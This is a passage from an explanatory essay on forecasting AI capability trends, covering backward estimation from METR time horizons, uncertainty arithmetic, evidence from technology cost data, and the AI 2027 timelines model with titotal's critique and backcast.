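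The essay suggests assuming that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, if AI's current trend began seven years ago, the chance that it ends within the next s years is s ÷ (7 + s), which is 22% for two years. The essay offers this only as a default for people who distrust more detailed models. Someone estimating backward doesn't need such a rule for changes in the borrowed series, because they are already in its record.

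Floors cause trouble mainly when estimating backward. Random guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so halving a score of 40% gives 20%, which is worse than a model with no knowledge would do. Coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers, was 1 before the assistance existed. If it is 2 today and the forecaster halves it for each year back, the estimate is 1 for last year and 0.5 for the year before, which would mean that the tools halved programmers' speed. AI tools can slow programmers down, but the fact that earlier tools were less capable doesn't imply that they did.

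The usual remedy is to extrapolate only the part above the floor:

starting value = floor + (anchor − floor) × 2^(−elapsed time ÷ doubling time)

If uplift has a floor of 1 and the part above the floor doubles every year, an uplift of 2 today implies 1.5 last year and 1.25 the year before. The borrowed rate must therefore describe growth above the floor. A rate measured on the whole uplift would be too slow, because every value includes the constant 1, which doesn't grow.

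The formula sets no lower limit on time horizons, but in practice there is one, because few human tasks take less than a second. METR's fastest rate puts GPT-3's horizon at 3 thousandths of a second, which implies that growth must have been slower at some point in the past. Projecting forward rarely produces such a clear sign of error. Even a horizon of a thousand years is not clearly wrong, because nobody knows whether horizons have a ceiling, or where it would be.

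### What is known about the inputs

A forecaster can improve on a borrowed rate by looking at what drives growth, such as the amount of computation that companies buy. Some of this is on record for the past, but for the future there are only plans and forecasts.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much the difference matters. In their model, the time horizon depends on training computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use computation, and new ideas may become harder to find as the algorithms get better. If experiments use ever more computation at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to that growth. When training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, the result is:

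growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of research computation

Here c is a constant, so if computation grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. For OpenAI between 2018 and 2025, the two grew at nearly the same rate, so c is about 1.

The model holds only if multiplying computation by a given factor raises the horizon by the same proportion at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family have the same algorithms but differ in computation. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after the researchers adjusted for how efficiently the developers had used the computation. At that slope, ten times as much training computation raises the horizon about 2.8-fold if the algorithms stay the same. Gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest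 models, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive.

They then used OpenAI's projection of its spending, as reported by *The Information*, in which computation grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Models reach a 50% horizon of one month in 2029 under the old trend and in 2033 with the projected slowdown. The slowdown delays an 80% horizon of one month by seven years. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon, so more of its growth falls in the slow years. If returns to computation diminish as they seem to in the largest Llama models, the delays grow, and a 50% horizon of one week arrives seven years late instead of two.

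When the same relation is used backward, its input is partly known. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's past spending from its tax filings and from Epoch AI's data. If a company's research computation grew 50-fold between the starting date and an anchor of 4 hours, and c is 1, the starting value is 4.8 minutes. This method replaces a borrowed doubling time with a record of what the company bought. The record is rough, because converting dollars into computation requires guessing which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them. If the estimated growth in computation is twice the true growth, the starting value is half what it should be, which is a much smaller error than METR's fastest rate produced in the GPT-4 test.

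The model assumes that computation limits research more than labour does. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. By the paper's rough calculation, if the model included human researchers, halving the growth of computation would cut the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. Including AI systems that do research could change the result much more.

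There is now some evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI development. METR found a speed-up of about 1.9 times at Anthropic, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster scaling of training computation wasn't the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This fits badly with growth proportional to computation, but it doesn't directly refute it, because Whitfill and colleagues count experiments as well as training, and the assessment covers a single company. METR also says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the assessment.

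Cotra (2026) observes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' slowdown forecast, models reach a one-month horizon in 2033. Both forecasts start from the present level of AI. They differ because they make different assumptions about inputs and feedback after the anchor, and those assumptions don't change the horizon of a model released in 2023.

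### When the backward estimate is safer

A backward estimate is usually safer when the borrowed series covers the whole period between the starting date and the anchor, because the series then includes any change of pace. For the audits, METR's fitted doubling time of 131 days gives a starting value of 44 seconds, while the 151-day doubling time of the line joining GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 gives about 95 seconds. The two estimates differ by only about a factor of 2, though both assume that auditing followed the software trend.

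The forward estimate has the same uncertainty as the backward one, plus uncertainty about future growth. At a doubling time of 151 days, the audit horizon grows about 150-fold over three years, from 4 hours to about 600. If the growth rate halves tomorrow because companies buy fewer chips, the horizon grows only 12-fold, to about 50 hours. The estimate for three years ago is 95 seconds in either case.

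Estimating backward is riskier when the anchor comes soon after a break, as o1 did, or when its score is close to the ceiling, where very different histories lead to nearly the same score today. A model that passes 97% of audits may have improved slowly for years or learned the task in the past six months, so the estimate of its past performance depends entirely on the borrowed rate. The risk also depends on distance from the anchor, so a forecast for next year can be safer than an estimate for 2019, even if the past is better documented.

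Forward forecasts are also easier to check. Anyone who projected forward from Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025 could compare the result with Opus 4.6's horizon a few months later and correct the growth rate. A mistaken backward estimate of an older model's horizon can go unnoticed indefinitely, especially if that model is no longer available.

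## How uncertainty in a borrowed rate is calculated

A forecaster who borrows a growth rate should give a range for the starting value as well as a single estimate. The width of the range depends on errors in the anchor, errors in the borrowed rate and year-to-year irregularities in growth. It is easiest to combine them in doublings, because an error of one doubling always means a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, their variances add:

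variance of the starting value = σₐ² + t² × σᵣ² + t × σₙ²

Here t is the number of years between the starting value and the anchor, and each σ is a standard deviation.

The anchor error, σₐ, stays the same however far back the estimate goes. A forecaster can calculate it from a published 95% interval by dividing log₂(upper end ÷ lower end) by 3.92, the number of standard deviations in such an interval. METR's historical error bars, a factor of 2 in either direction, give about 0.5 doublings. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, gives 0.95 doublings.

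The rate error, σᵣ, is in doublings per year. Its effect grows in proportion to t, so its contribution to the variance grows with t².

The noise, σₙ, is the typical amount by which growth in a single year departs from the long-run rate. METR's GPT-4 figures, for example, barely rose during 2023. Fast and slow years partly cancel out, so the variance from noise grows only in proportion to t.

### A worked example

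In the audit example, suppose the 4-hour anchor has an error of 0.5 doublings and the borrowed rate of 2 doublings per year has a standard deviation of 0.7. The central estimate for three years back is still 3.75 minutes, a fall of 6 doublings, or 64-fold. Leaving out noise for now, the variance is:

0.5² + 3² × 0.7² = 0.25 + 4.41 = 4.66

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance, about 2.2 doublings. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations either way, from 3.2 to 8.8 doublings. Over this range, the starting horizon is 9 to 440 times shorter than the measured one, which puts it between 33 seconds and 26 minutes.

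Uncertainty in the rate accounts for 95% of the variance. A perfect anchor would narrow the range only slightly, to between 10-fold and 410-fold. Halving the uncertainty in the rate would narrow it to between 23-fold and 180-fold, so an analyst with limited time should look for a better rate.

The advice changes for shorter distances because the anchor error is larger than the rate error until t × 0.7 exceeds 0.5, at about 0.7 years. With an anchor as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6, the anchor error stays larger until about 1.4 years.

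The 3.75-minute estimate is a median, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. The mean of the same distribution is about 11 minutes, because the high values are much further from the median in minutes than the low ones. An analyst should say which one they are reporting.

The formula also assumes that the errors in the anchor and the rate are uncorrelated. This fails when the anchor is one of the points used to fit the rate. If a test overstated the newest model's horizon, it also made the fitted line too steep. The two errors partly cancel when the analyst estimates backward, because the analyst starts too high and then subtracts too much, but they add up when the analyst projects forward. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the standard deviation in the example would be 1.9 doublings for three years back and 2.4 for three years ahead. The audit anchor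 isn't part of METR's series, so this partial cancellation doesn't apply to it.

### Evidence from 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested the second and third terms of the formula on the costs of technologies. They collected yearly records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, including transistors, solar panels, milk, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. The median decline was about 7% per year, and the fastest, for DNA sequencing, was 57%.

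Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost, y, changes by a constant amount μ plus a random shock n, whose standard deviation is K:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

A forecaster doesn't know μ, so they average the last m yearly changes and extend that average t years ahead. The forecast error has two parts:

error = t × (μ − estimated μ) + sum of t future shocks

The estimated μ is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K² ÷ m. Multiplying the error by t multiplies the variance by t², which gives t² × K² ÷ m. The future shocks are independent of one another, so their variances add up to t × K². The expected squared error is therefore:

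K² × (t + t² ÷ m)

The two parts are equal when t equals m. For a forecaster with five years of history, noise adds more uncertainty to forecasts less than five years ahead, and the rate adds more to longer forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on past data. For each year in their records, they estimated the rate from the previous five yearly changes, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecasts with the recorded costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with the number of years ahead, as the formula predicts, and shrank as expected when the rate was estimated from longer histories, up to 16 years.

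Actual squared errors were about twice the predicted ones, even after an allowance for having to estimate K from so few years. The researchers attribute the gap to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of fast progress tends to follow another, so shocks cancel out less than the simple model assumes. Adding an autocorrelation parameter of 0.63 made the predictions match the actual errors at nearly all distances, but the researchers chose that value to fit these same errors. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gives only 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low. The study is therefore better evidence for how errors grow with distance than for how large they are.

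The choice of technologies probably made the results look better too. The 13 that the researchers dropped include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They decided which to drop using each technology's full record, which a forecaster partway through that period wouldn't have had.

Forecasts have a wide range even for a technology with a long record of its own. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in solar panel prices to forecast that prices would keep falling by about 10% per year after 2013. They still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

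Nobody has tested intervals for AI capabilities on anything like this scale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers, lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, an analyst can't check whether 80% intervals for AI contain the true value 80% of the time.

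### Adding noise to the example

The analyst has only one measurement of auditing ability, so they must borrow the noise as well as the rate. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have noisier costs. One of their two fitted curves implies noise of about 0.9 doublings for something that improves by 2 doublings per year. The table adds this noise to the example.

| Years back | Variance from anchor | Variance from noise | Variance from rate | 80% range, as a factor either way |
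|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.43 | 4.41 | 11 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 4.86 | 17.64 | 69 |

The anchor contributes the most uncertainty for about the first four months, noise contributes the most from then until about 20 months, and the rate contributes the most after that. The 80% range at three years is now 6-fold to 680-fold, compared with 9-fold to 440-fold before, which puts the starting value between 21 seconds and 40 minutes. If the noise is as strongly autocorrelated as in the cost data, it contributes 1.6 times as much variance over three years, and the range widens to between 5-fold and 860-fold.

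The estimate of 0.9 doublings of noise is uncertain because both fitted curves extrapolate beyond their data, in which even DNA sequencing improved by only 1.2 doublings per year. The other curve gives 1.5 doublings of noise, which would make the range 3-fold to 1,400-fold. Costs may also be a poor guide to the noise in time horizons.

Ranges this wide are not unusual in long-range forecasting. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that solar panels will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours of energy per year in 2050, with a 90% prediction interval. That is a 16-fold range, even though solar power has decades of its own data.

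### Why METR's own interval is too narrow

The rate error of 0.7 doublings per year is about four times the uncertainty METR reports for its software trend. METR's original doubling time of 207 days equals 1.76 doublings per year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.52 to 2.20 and a standard deviation of about 0.17. Using 0.17 in the worked example, without noise, would narrow the range from 9–440-fold to 34–120-fold.

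That narrower range would be wrong for audits because the interval measures only how much the trend depends on which tasks and models happened to be in the data. For their forecast of when models will reach a one-month horizon, Kwa and colleagues repeatedly drew new sets of tasks and models at random from the original ones, with some items appearing more than once and others not at all, and fitted the trend again each time. Every new set still consists of METR's own software tasks, so the spread of the results can't show how quickly models improved at auditing.

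What the analyst needs is a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the rate in a new field. A confidence interval for the average rate of past fields gets narrower as more fields are measured and would eventually shrink to almost nothing. A prediction interval can't become narrower than the real differences between fields. If the rates in n fields have a standard deviation of s, the standard deviations to use are:

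for the average of all such fields: s ÷ √n

for one new field: s × √(1 + 1 ÷ n)

The four computer-hardware technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data show the difference. Costs fell by 30% per year for laser diodes, 36% for memory chips, 39% for transistors and 44% for hard drives. An 80% confidence interval for the average runs from 33% to 42%, and an 80% prediction interval for a fifth hardware technology runs from 26% to 47%. Both intervals use a multiplier of 1.64 instead of 1.28 because s is also uncertain with only four cases. If an analyst knows the fifth technology's cost today and wants to estimate its cost ten years ago, the confidence interval implies that it cost 53 to 240 times as much then, and the prediction interval implies 21 to 610 times.

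Even the wider interval covers only technologies of the same kind. The 57% fall for DNA sequencing is above its upper end, and the 10% fall for solar panels is far below its lower end. An analyst therefore has to decide which fields resemble the new one before calculating anything, because no formula for the spread can correct a bad choice.

When the rate comes from one field, the analyst can divide its variance into two parts:

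σᵣ² = (error in the measured rate)² + (spread between fields)²

In the audit example, the uncertainty of 0.17 in METR's software trend and the spread of 0.68 between fields combine to give a σᵣ of 0.70. If METR measured its trend perfectly, σᵣ would fall only to 0.68. Measuring more software tasks would therefore hardly help someone estimate past auditing ability, but a trend from even one other kind of office work might help considerably.

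The assumed spread of 0.68 may be too small. The central 80% of the distribution covers doubling times from about 4 to 11 months, but METR's comparison of fields found doubling times from 3 to 20 months. A doubling time of 3 months is 4 doublings per year, nearly three standard deviations above the assumed average. If audits could resemble any of those fields, the analyst needs a larger spread. For algorithmic progress, where plausible yearly factors range from 1 to 50, the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5.6 doublings per year.

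The analyst can also count noise twice. If the analyst calculates the spread from each comparison field's actual growth over three years, the spread already includes three years of noise, because some fields will have grown quickly due to their long-run rate and others due to luck. For an estimate three years back, the analyst should then leave out the separate noise term.

### Averaging rates and doubling times

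An analyst with several comparison fields needs a central rate as well as a spread, and the central rate depends on whether they average doubling times or growth rates. Suppose one field has a doubling time of 4 months and another 20 months. The average doubling time is 12 months, or 1 doubling per year. But the growth rates are 3 and 0.6 doublings per year, which average 1.8, or a doubling time of 6.7 months.

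| What the analyst averages | Growth over three years | Horizon for audits three years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling times | 8-fold | 30 minutes |
| Growth rates | 42-fold | 5.7 minutes |

Averaging the fields' doubling times implies slower growth than averaging their growth rates, unless all the fields grow at the same rate, because a very slow field raises the average doubling time a lot. A field with no growth has an infinite doubling time, which makes the average doubling time infinite, but its growth rate is zero, so the average growth rate stays finite.

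To estimate a starting value at a fixed date, the analyst should average the growth rates rather than the starting values. The number of doublings in three years is proportional to the growth rate, so the average rate gives the average number of doublings, and the error formula describes the spread around it. The two starting values are 28 seconds and 69 minutes, so their average of about 35 minutes comes almost entirely from the slower-growing field.

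Averaging doubling times suits a different question, how long ago the horizon was at a given level. A 64-fold rise takes 2 years in the faster field and 10 years in the slower one. The average is 6 years, the same as six doublings at the average doubling time of 12 months.

The same problem affects ranges. A range that is symmetrical in doubling time, such as "6 months, give or take 3", is lopsided in growth. Over three years, a doubling time of 9 months gives 16-fold growth, 6 months gives 64-fold and 3 months gives 4,096-fold, so the central figure is 4 times the lowest but only a 64th of the highest. Converting to doublings per year before choosing a range avoids this. A median is also safer than an average, because when the number of fields is odd, the same field is in the middle whether they are ranked by doubling time or by doublings per year.

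### Predicting a rate from patents

An analyst can look for a feature of a technology that predicts how fast it improves, instead of borrowing an average from other fields. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020; final version 2021) does this for nearly every technology in the US patent system. It divides the patents into 1,757 groups, each containing patents that use the same scientific knowledge for the same purpose. Most of these groups have no long record of performance, so the researchers had the same problem as someone with no early measurements of an AI capability.

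Their predictor is centrality, a measure of how important a group's patents are in the network of citations between patents. The evidence for it comes from *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020), an earlier study that compared several patent-based predictors on 30 technologies with measured improvement rates. The study used cross-validation, which means fitting a predictor on some of the technologies and testing it on the others. Centrality was the most reliable predictor and explained 64% of the variance in improvement rates.

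MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports predicted improvement rates ranging from 2% per year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 216%, for a group of systems that exchange information over several channels. More than 80% of the technology groups improve by less than 25% per year. An analyst who borrowed the researchers' 42% rate for computer chips would therefore overestimate progress in most other technologies.

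Explaining 64% of the variance leaves 36% unexplained, so the standard deviation falls only to 60% of its original size (the square root of 0.36). Suppose an equally good predictor existed for AI capabilities and reduced the rate error in the audit example from 0.7 to 0.42 doublings per year. Without noise, the range for three years back would narrow from between 9-fold and 440-fold to between 19-fold and 210-fold. That is a real improvement, but the ends of the range would still differ by a factor of 11.

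The error could be larger for the technologies where a prediction is most needed. MIT News reports that the patents of the 30 measured technologies make up less than 15% of the US total, and quotes Singh saying that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured performance over long periods in software and clinical medicine. The fastest predicted rates are mostly in software. Nobody knows whether centrality works as well there as it does in the 30 technologies used to derive the formula. The approach would be useful for AI if someone found a similar predictor, perhaps how easily a computer can check the answers, but testing it would first require measured growth rates in enough fields.

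### Rates that share a source

Several published rates that agree with one another seem to justify a narrower range. They do so only if their errors are independent. If n estimates of the same rate each have a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of their average is:

s² × (1 ÷ n + (1 − 1 ÷ n) × ρ)

Suppose an analyst averages five estimates of the software growth rate, each with an error of 0.35 doublings per year. The average has an error of 0.16 if the errors are independent, but 0.32 if the correlation between them is 0.8. In the correlated case, averaging five estimates is only slightly more accurate than using one.

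High correlations are likely in AI because many analyses use the same measurements. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence available up to 12 August 2026. He selected 62 AI systems and collected 71 quantitative findings, mostly benchmark results. METR's current time-horizon series supplied 52 of the findings, or 73%.

Costa converts this concentration into an effective number of sources. He squares each source's share of the findings and adds up the squares, which gives 0.542. The sum would be 1 if all the findings came from one source and 0.5 if they came equally from two. Dividing 1 by 0.542 gives an effective number of 1.85, so although the audit has 16 sources, its findings are slightly more concentrated than if they came equally from two.

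The audit is a preprint by one author, who describes his selection as a sample, not a complete record. The 1.85 shows why independent growth rates may be scarce, but not how many exist, because he counted measurements rather than published growth rates. The forum post that puts growth at 10-fold per year, ErnestScribbler's re-analysis and AISI's software trend at 80% reliability all use METR's data. If METR's long tasks are easier for AI than real work of the same length, all three rates share that error. Studies that collect their own data can also overlap, as when Lyptus reused all five of Peters's benchmarks.

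Rates from the same source can also differ because the test changed, as happened when METR enlarged its task suite. Costa compared the horizons of seven models on both versions and found that one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Averaging the old and new rates would mix two scales, and the gap between the rates would be little evidence of how growth differs between fields.

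Independent estimates of the software rate would leave most of the uncertainty about audits unchanged, because averaging them reduces only the error in the measured rate, which is the smaller part of σᵣ. The larger part is the spread between fields. To estimate it, the analyst needs measurements from different fields, preferably by groups that chose their own tasks and timed their own experts. If one group measured all the fields, the same mistake in each measurement could make the fields' growth rates look more alike than they are, and the prediction interval would be too narrow.

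## Running a forecast backward to test it

A forecasting model that starts from one measurement also gives a value for every earlier date, based on its growth rate and the shape of its curve. Where researchers have measured the capability at an earlier date, we can compare their result with the model's value. Forecasters call this a backcast, a term planners use in a different sense.

The test assumes that the model's starting date isn't special. If a model describes how AI progress works, someone who started it in 2022 should get the same relative speeds as someone who started it in 2025. A forecaster can reject this assumption by arguing that growth changed shortly before the starting date, but then the model should include that change.

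### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-documented case is a dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025 with several research supplements. In one of these, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a leading company would build a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizons until they are long enough for such a system. It has four main inputs:

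- **Anchor:** 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is a single number with no range.
- **Doubling time:** 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9. Lifland and Jurkovic chose it by weighing up METR's trends of 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024, and 2.5 months on a separate set of programming problems.
- **Shape of the curve:** Lifland gave 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to slowing growth. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.
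- **Research speed-up:** AI tools make AI research faster, by a factor of about 1.1 at the start and, in Lifland's median estimate, 8.5 once the superhuman coder exists.

Jurkovic thought a horizon of 1.5 working months would be enough, while Lifland required 10 years. Both got a median arrival date in 2027.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, objects to nearly every part of this, including the missing range on the anchor. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* calls a range plausible but says it would have made little difference. That seems right for the forecast. Getting from 15 minutes to 1.5 working months, or 250 hours, takes about ten doublings. If the true anchor were half as long, the model would need one more doubling, which adds 4.5 months. By comparison, varying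 the doubling time from 2.5 to 9 months moves the arrival from 25 months away to 90. (These figures leave out the research speed-up.) The missing range matters more in a backcast, because halving the anchor halves every past value.

### Research speed in 2022

The model's past was easy to calculate because its code moves forward one day at a time. By making the time step negative, titotal ran it backward and got a research speed of about 0.6 for 2022, compared with about 1.1 at the start of the simulation. On those rounded figures, research had become 83% faster in about three years. (The post says 66%.)

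Either figure conflicts with an estimate by Jurkovic, one of the model's creators. He had guessed that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster. Nobody had measured the speed-up, so this comparison tests the model's consistency with his estimate but not its accuracy.

The cause turned out to be a bug. Let f be the fraction of the progress towards a superhuman coder that AI has made since the simulation began, so that f is 0 at the start, 1 at the end and negative before the start. With Lifland's median values, the code calculated:

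speed-up = 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)^f

Lifland had intended to apply the growth only to the part of the speed-up above 1:

speed-up = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)^f

This is the same correction for a floor that coding uplift needs. The two formulas agree at the start and the end but nowhere else:

| Position (f) | Speed-up as coded | Speed-up as intended |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.14 | 1.001 |
| −0.5 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
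| 0 (start) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 1 (superhuman coder) | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The model averages this speed-up with a constant 1 for computation, which AI tools don't affect, so its overall research speed never falls below 0.5. But any value below 1 is absurd if 1 means research without AI.

The backcast exposed a bug that also affected the forecast. At the halfway point to the superhuman coder, the code had AI speeding up research about threefold, but Lifland had intended less than twofold. Fixing the bug alone made the median arrival date about nine months later.

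A failed backcast doesn't show which part of a model to repair, and repairs that pass the test can imply very different futures. Before anyone knew about the bug, titotal worked out what the coded formula would need to give a speed of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025. The speed-up at the superhuman coder would have to be only 1.17, so AI would hardly accelerate research at all. The intended formula also gives sensible values for both dates, but its speed-up at the superhuman coder is still 8.5.

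### Horizons before 2025

The second backcast could be checked against measurements. On titotal's graph, the median superexponential curve was far from METR's earlier data. The exponential curve was closer but still didn't fit well.

AI Futures Project found this surprising, because the exponential curve should have given values that were too low for the early models, since its doubling time of 4.5 months is shorter than METR's long-run figure. The bug had hidden the problem by slowing down past research.

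A simplified calculation with Lifland's central values shows the effect. It goes back 57 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-3, whose 80% horizon METR puts at 2 seconds. It also assumes that a superhuman coder needed another 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace, which is roughly the model's median.

| Version of the model | Progress since GPT-3, in months at the 2024 pace | GPT-3, exponential | GPT-3, superexponential |
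|---|---|---|---|
| As coded | 44 | 1.1 seconds | 10 seconds |
| As intended | 58 | 0.12 seconds | 4 seconds |

With the bug, the exponential curve is within a factor of 2 of the measurement because two errors cancel. Fixing the bug makes the exponential estimate 16 times too low, while the superexponential one is too high by only a factor of 2. AI Futures Project reports the same reversal in its corrected graphs, where the exponential curve misses the three earliest models but fits those from 2024 onward better than before.

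The group attributes much of the corrected curve's good fit to luck, because it hadn't run a backcast before publishing. It says a backcast would have revealed the bug, which is a good reason to run one, even for people who don't trust the early data.

The oldest models' horizons are less trustworthy because they depend on METR's suite of very short tasks, so AI Futures Project gives models before GPT-3.5 much less weight. It also thinks GPT-3's 80% horizon should be essentially zero. The group had left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off a published graph, and titotal complained that adding them made the curve look worse. But if GPT-3's true horizon was close to zero, the corrected superexponential curve fits worse than it appears to, because its estimate of 4 seconds for GPT-3 is already too high.

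### An anchor in the future

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their second method, which starts the horizon curve later. They estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's research-engineering problems, and then guessed what the horizon and doubling time would be at that point, so the curve's start was also a forecast.

One way to test such a model is to run it back to the present. Lifland's median put the RE-Bench milestone about 1.8 years away, when the horizon would be about 2.5 hours and the doubling time about 3 months. Going back 1.8 years at that rate, before accounting for any research speed-up, gives a horizon of about 1 minute for early 2025. The superexponential version gives about 4 minutes, but the measured value was 15 minutes. titotal remarks that the exponential version behaves as if progress would stop for two years and then resume.

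Part of the mismatch comes from how horizons are defined. In a note added in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic explain that this method, unlike METR, measures horizons by how long tasks take top experts, so its horizons are shorter than METR's. Still, AI Futures Project accepted that it had combined the parts of this method badly.

### The case for a curve that fits the past less well

AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and dropped one of its arguments for superexponential growth, which was based on the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it. titotal pointed out that if the delay was longer for earlier models, their capabilities existed earlier than the graph shows, and real growth was slower. The group also corrected other problems found by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few small improvements. Together, the changes moved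 Lifland's median for the horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The group kept the superexponential curve and now thinks it should have given that curve more than 45%, mostly for reasons that don't depend on the historical fit.

One reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, since horizons are measured in human time. A plain exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible after a finite amount of progress, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The other reason is that long projects depend heavily on planning, dividing up the work and correcting mistakes, and the group expects these skills to carry over from one long task to another better than specialised knowledge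 does. Going from one-year to two-year tasks should then take less progress than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

According to titotal, the second argument may be backward for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur might complete a week-long job by following tutorials, whereas a year-long job needs someone with years of experience.

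Even if both arguments are right, they don't show when growth starts to speed up. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial for tasks of weeks to months. The model applied it from 15 minutes onward, and the backcast extended it to horizons of a few seconds. So past measurements can't refute his argument, but it also gives little support for a curve that was already accelerating in 2025.

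The group also says that a trend can change. If growth sped up in 2024 and the faster pace continues, a forecaster who uses that pace should expect a poor backcast to 2020. That is reasonable, and METR's and Epoch AI's data both contain signs of such a change. But a forecaster who gives this explanation after a failed test can excuse almost any failure. The explanation would be more convincing if the forecaster named the date of the change in advance and required a good fit from then on.

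In practice the group does use backcasts to limit its choices. When Lifland compared the difficulty of tasks lasting weeks and years, his intuitions implied that each doubling should take 30% less progress than the last. He used 8% for the next version of the model, partly because 30% backcasts poorly. In the simplified calculation above, without the research speed-up, a 30% reduction gives GPT-3 a horizon of 43 seconds, which is about 20 times too high.

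### Changing the anchor without changing the rate

Another of titotal's tests changed the model's starting anchor. A Reddit user had replaced the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The superexponential curve takes 45 months to reach infinity regardless of its anchor.

AI Futures Project replies that anyone who changes the anchor should also change the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, the doubling time depends on the horizon, not the date. There are about 36 doublings between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes. If each took 10% less time than the one before, and the doubling at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the first would have taken about 16 years. Starting from 15 nanoseconds with a 4.5-month doubling time therefore produces a different curve.

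The reply is correct, and it makes a growth rate harder to borrow from another field. A forecaster can apply a constant doubling time from one field to another field's anchor at any level. On a superexponential curve, the doubling time changes with the horizon, so the forecaster also has to decide whether a 15-minute horizon in accounting corresponds to a 15-minute horizon in software. If it doesn't, the borrowed doubling time comes from the wrong part of the curve.

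### How the horizon forecast fared

By early 2026 there were enough new measurements to test the model forward as well. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses the results as a pace, where 1 means on schedule. METR's 80% horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the group's publicised graph. It took a year to cover what that curve covered in about eight months.

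AI Futures Project had drawn the curve in that graph separately from the model to give a rough idea of the scenario, which titotal learned by asking about it. The group later found an error in the drawing. It had meant each doubling of the horizon to get 15% easier, but the code applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm, so the curve rose too quickly in 2025.

The 1.04 is a good result for the model, with some qualifications. The group took its central trajectory from simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, to match the scenario, although Lifland's median at the time was five months later. It also adjusted the comparison for METR's new task suite. According to AI Futures Project, its newer model would have scored between 0.66 and 1.04 if it had existed in April 2025.

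Less than a year of data is also weak evidence about the curve's disputed shape. After a year, the superexponential curve is only about 20% above the exponential one, well within METR's usual error. The result therefore supports the guessed doubling time more than the 10% reduction.

A longer test will be harder to carry out. The same kind of trajectory gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (around 120 hours) by the end of 2026, and METR already considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

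### Two curves with the same past

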